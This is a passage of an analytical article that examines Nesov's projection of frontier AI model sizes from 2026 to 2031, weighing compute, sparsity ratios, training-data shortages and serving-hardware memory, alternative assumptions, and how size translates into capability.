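Nesov starts from the electrical power a leading developer could devote to pretraining one model and converts it into FLOP by assuming a three-month run at 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak speed. Nesov then uses the scaling laws to estimate the number of active parameters, multiplies by the total-to-active ratio to get the total number of parameters, and uses the memory of the serving hardware to set an upper limit on that total.

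| Year | Power for pretraining | Compute (FLOP) | Total-to-active ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Serving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
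| 2030 | 7 GW | 10²⁹ | 30 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | No estimate |

Epoch AI estimates Astra's training compute at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 28% below Nesov's figure in the 2026 row, even though it includes the stages after pretraining. Astra's leaked parameter count matches the one in that row.

In this projection, compute grows about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031, and total parameters grow about 140-fold. Model size would almost keep pace with compute, after lagging far behind it since 2020. The square-root rule alone would give a 13-fold increase, to about 140 trillion parameters. The rest comes from the higher ratio, which multiplies the total by 2.6, and from the shortage of training data, which multiplies it by almost 4.

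### What drives the jump in 2028

Before rounding, the 2028 model is 22 times the size of the 2026 one. More compute accounts for a factor of 3.9, the higher ratio for 2.6 and the data shortage for 2.1.

The compute figure assumes that a developer has 10 gigawatts of AI chips at the end of 2027 and uses 3 of them to pretrain a single model. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and had been tripling its capacity every year, so reaching 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would be a slowdown. Using 3 gigawatts on one model is a bolder assumption, because it would take about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whereas OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At Nesov's rental prices, the run would cost about $10 billion.

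The ratio rises from 8 to 30 because Nesov expects Nvidia's Kyber racks to provide enough memory. A 2027 model with a ratio of 30 would have 96 trillion parameters, just above the 83 trillion that four Rubin racks can serve at the target speed of 80 tokens per second. The 2028 limit is far higher, so Nesov switches to the higher ratio that year. Developers could choose a ratio in between, which would spread the jump over several years.

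They may also have less reason to choose a high ratio by then. Nesov acknowledges that sparsity helps less when data is scarce, and in this projection data gets scarcer every year. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens at a ratio of 30, compared with 630 trillion at a ratio of 8.

Nesov's projection makes up for a shortage of data equally by enlarging the model and by repeating the data, so less data means a larger model. With 100 trillion unique tokens instead of the assumed 200 trillion, the model would have about 330 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion. If the developer had 200 trillion tokens and only repeated them, the model would have 112 trillion parameters and train on the text 4.5 times, slightly more than small sparse models tolerated in experiments.

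The last assumption is that Kyber racks arrive on time with 110 terabytes of memory each. The reported delay and the smaller Rubin Ultra chip put that in doubt. If each rack has half the memory, four Kyber racks could serve 221 trillion parameters by Nesov's formula, slightly fewer than the projected model has. Without Kyber, four 72-chip Rubin Ultra racks could serve about 110 trillion. A developer willing to accept 40 tokens per second could link ten of those 72-chip racks and serve about 276 trillion, not counting network delays.

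Google may be less affected. A 240-trillion-parameter model takes up 120 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, less than half the memory in a Google TPU 8i pod. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, reports that SemiAnalysis also thinks the Kyber delay gives Google and AMD a chance to overtake Nvidia in the size of their scale-up systems.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the ratio of total to active parameters stays at 8 in 2028, with 120 training tokens per active parameter. Nesov's compute then gives:

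active parameters = √(2 × 10²⁸ / (6 × 120)) ≈ 5.3 trillion

Training them would ideally take 632 trillion tokens, 3.2 times the assumed supply. An equal split multiplies the active parameters by the square root of 3.2, or about 1.8, to reach 9.4 trillion. The total parameter count is eight times that, or 75 trillion. This is less than a third of Nesov's projection, although the model would have more active parameters and cost more to run per token.

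The next table also shows the effect of cutting compute to a third. Sizes are total parameters in trillions.

| Pretraining compute | Total-to-active ratio | 2028, repeating data only | 2028, equal split | 2031, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's figure | 30 | 112 | 240 | 1,400 |
| Nesov's figure | 8 | 42 | 75 | 450 |
| A third of it | 30 | 65 | 104 | 630 |
| A third of it | 8 | 24 | 33 | 200 |

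Training compute in June 2028 could realistically be a third of Nesov's figure. Epoch AI puts its long-run growth at fivefold a year, which would take it from Astra's level to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, not far below Nesov's figure. But from GPT-4 to Astra it grew only threefold a year, and at that rate it would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost exactly a third of Nesov's figure.

Even threefold growth would bring training compute close to Nesov's figure for 2031, because Nesov already assumes that developers' fleets grow more slowly after 2027. But growth could be slower than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that leading developers have expanded faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of the stock, their growth will depend on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising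 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew no faster than that from now on, it would be about a third of Nesov's figure by mid-2031.

A range of 30 to 100 trillion parameters therefore seems more reasonable for 2028 than Nesov's 240 trillion, which depends on everything going well at once. Kyber is already late. The same reasoning gives roughly 200 to 600 trillion for 2031, but this estimate is much less certain because it applies the data rule to shortages far more severe than any researchers have tested at scale.

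### The case for slower growth

Customers' budgets could hold sizes down. Erdil guessed that most customers would choose models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, and nearly all estimates for today's leading models are in that range. But Erdil called the guess speculation, and serving very large models now looks far cheaper than it did in 2024.

Better training methods could also reduce the need for size again, as RL training did in 2025. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than the best competing models. If another technique cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance tenfold, the optimal model size would fall by about two-thirds. At recent rates, growth in compute would make up the difference in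 one and a half to two years.

The 5% annual growth that Omdia reports is a poor basis for a forecast. At that rate, 10 trillion parameters in 2026 would become only about 13 trillion in 2031. Omdia's Harrowell wrote that no developer had released a larger model than GPT-4 since 2023, but Kimi K3's published 2.8 trillion parameters now contradict that, even without leaks or estimates for closed models.

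Hardware plans are better evidence for slow growth in the next few years. *GPT 6*, a page that collects news about OpenAI's models, quotes an August 2026 comment from SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, would be useful for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". This is an outside firm's judgement, not OpenAI's plan, but it suggests that analysts close to the industry expect parameter counts to double next rather than grow 24-fold.

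Similarly, a comment on the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* predicts that the shortage of compute will keep the largest models near 10 trillion parameters until Kyber racks are widely available in 2028 or 2029. Developers could then serve models with 30 to 70 trillion parameters as efficiently. Models above 20 trillion might still come sooner if they need fewer reasoning tokens to reach the same quality, which would offset some of their higher cost per token.

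Expectations for Kyber vary widely, though. In a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, Nesov assumed 147 terabytes of memory per rack and concluded that models with up to 140 trillion parameters would be cheap to serve.

### The case for faster growth

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have returned to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra partly to large investments in pretraining. TechInsights' size estimate for Claude Mythos 5 is about three times Nesov's estimate for Opus 4 a year earlier.

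Epoch AI anticipated this in September 2025, because RL training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the budget. Developers had also kept building data centres while their training runs stayed small, so Epoch AI thought growth in training compute could "come back with a vengeance". It warned that the renewed growth might not last, because good pretraining data and RL tasks could run short.

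Falling costs also make large models easier to sell. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, $50 for Mythos 5, and $40 for Fable 5.2 in November. Nesov calculates that a developer could sell output from the 1,400-trillion-parameter model of 2031 at $150 per million tokens, the same price OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5 in 2025, with a gross margin of 70%.

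Nesov regards the projected sizes as closer to a minimum than a maximum. Extra total parameters add little to the cost per token, so once the hardware has enough memory for larger models, developers have little reason to leave it unused. This argument is weaker while memory is as scarce as it is in 2026.

Another reason to expect growth, according to Erdil, is that customers can afford more computation per task as hardware improves, and larger models gain more from the extra computation. A small model may lose track of a long task or miss the more complex patterns in a hard problem, however long it reasons.

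### Size and capability

A model with 24 times as many parameters would not be 24 times as capable, and it would improve less than earlier models did from a similar increase in size. With the same total-to-active ratio and number of tokens per parameter, it would need 24², or 576, times the compute, but Nesov's 2028 model uses only 15 times as much as its 2026 predecessor.

Nesov compares the two models by their effective pretraining compute, which counts improvements in design as if they were extra FLOP. The higher total-to-active ratio doubles the figure from 15 to 30. The data shortage cancels part of that gain, because the model trains on repeated text and is larger than ideal, so Nesov settles on about 20.

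With Liu and Gore's exponents, the reducible part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. Increasing compute by a factor of 20 lowers it by about 39%, whereas a factor of 576 would lower it by 65%.

To illustrate this, Nesov looks for a past model with about a twentieth of the effective compute assumed for Mythos 5. The closest match is the base model of GPT-4o, which probably also became GPT-5.1 after further training. By this comparison, the 2028 model would improve on Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 improved on GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

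That would be a large improvement, but much smaller than the parameter counts suggest. One reader took the 240 trillion parameters to mean that the model would handle tasks eight times as long as the existing trend predicts. Nesov replied that parameters don't directly determine capability, especially total parameters in a very sparse model.

From 2028 to 2031, compute grows another 11-fold and total parameters almost sixfold. The ratio stays at 30, so it adds no further gain, and the data shortage grows to a factor of 15. Nesov expects the improvement to be about a third smaller than the one from 2026 to 2028, even though it takes three years instead of two. Very large models might have advantages that their prediction error doesn't measure, and a new training method could make the projection irrelevant.

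Capability has also risen recently even when model size has not. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Over the same period, OpenAI's flagship model first shrank and then grew again.
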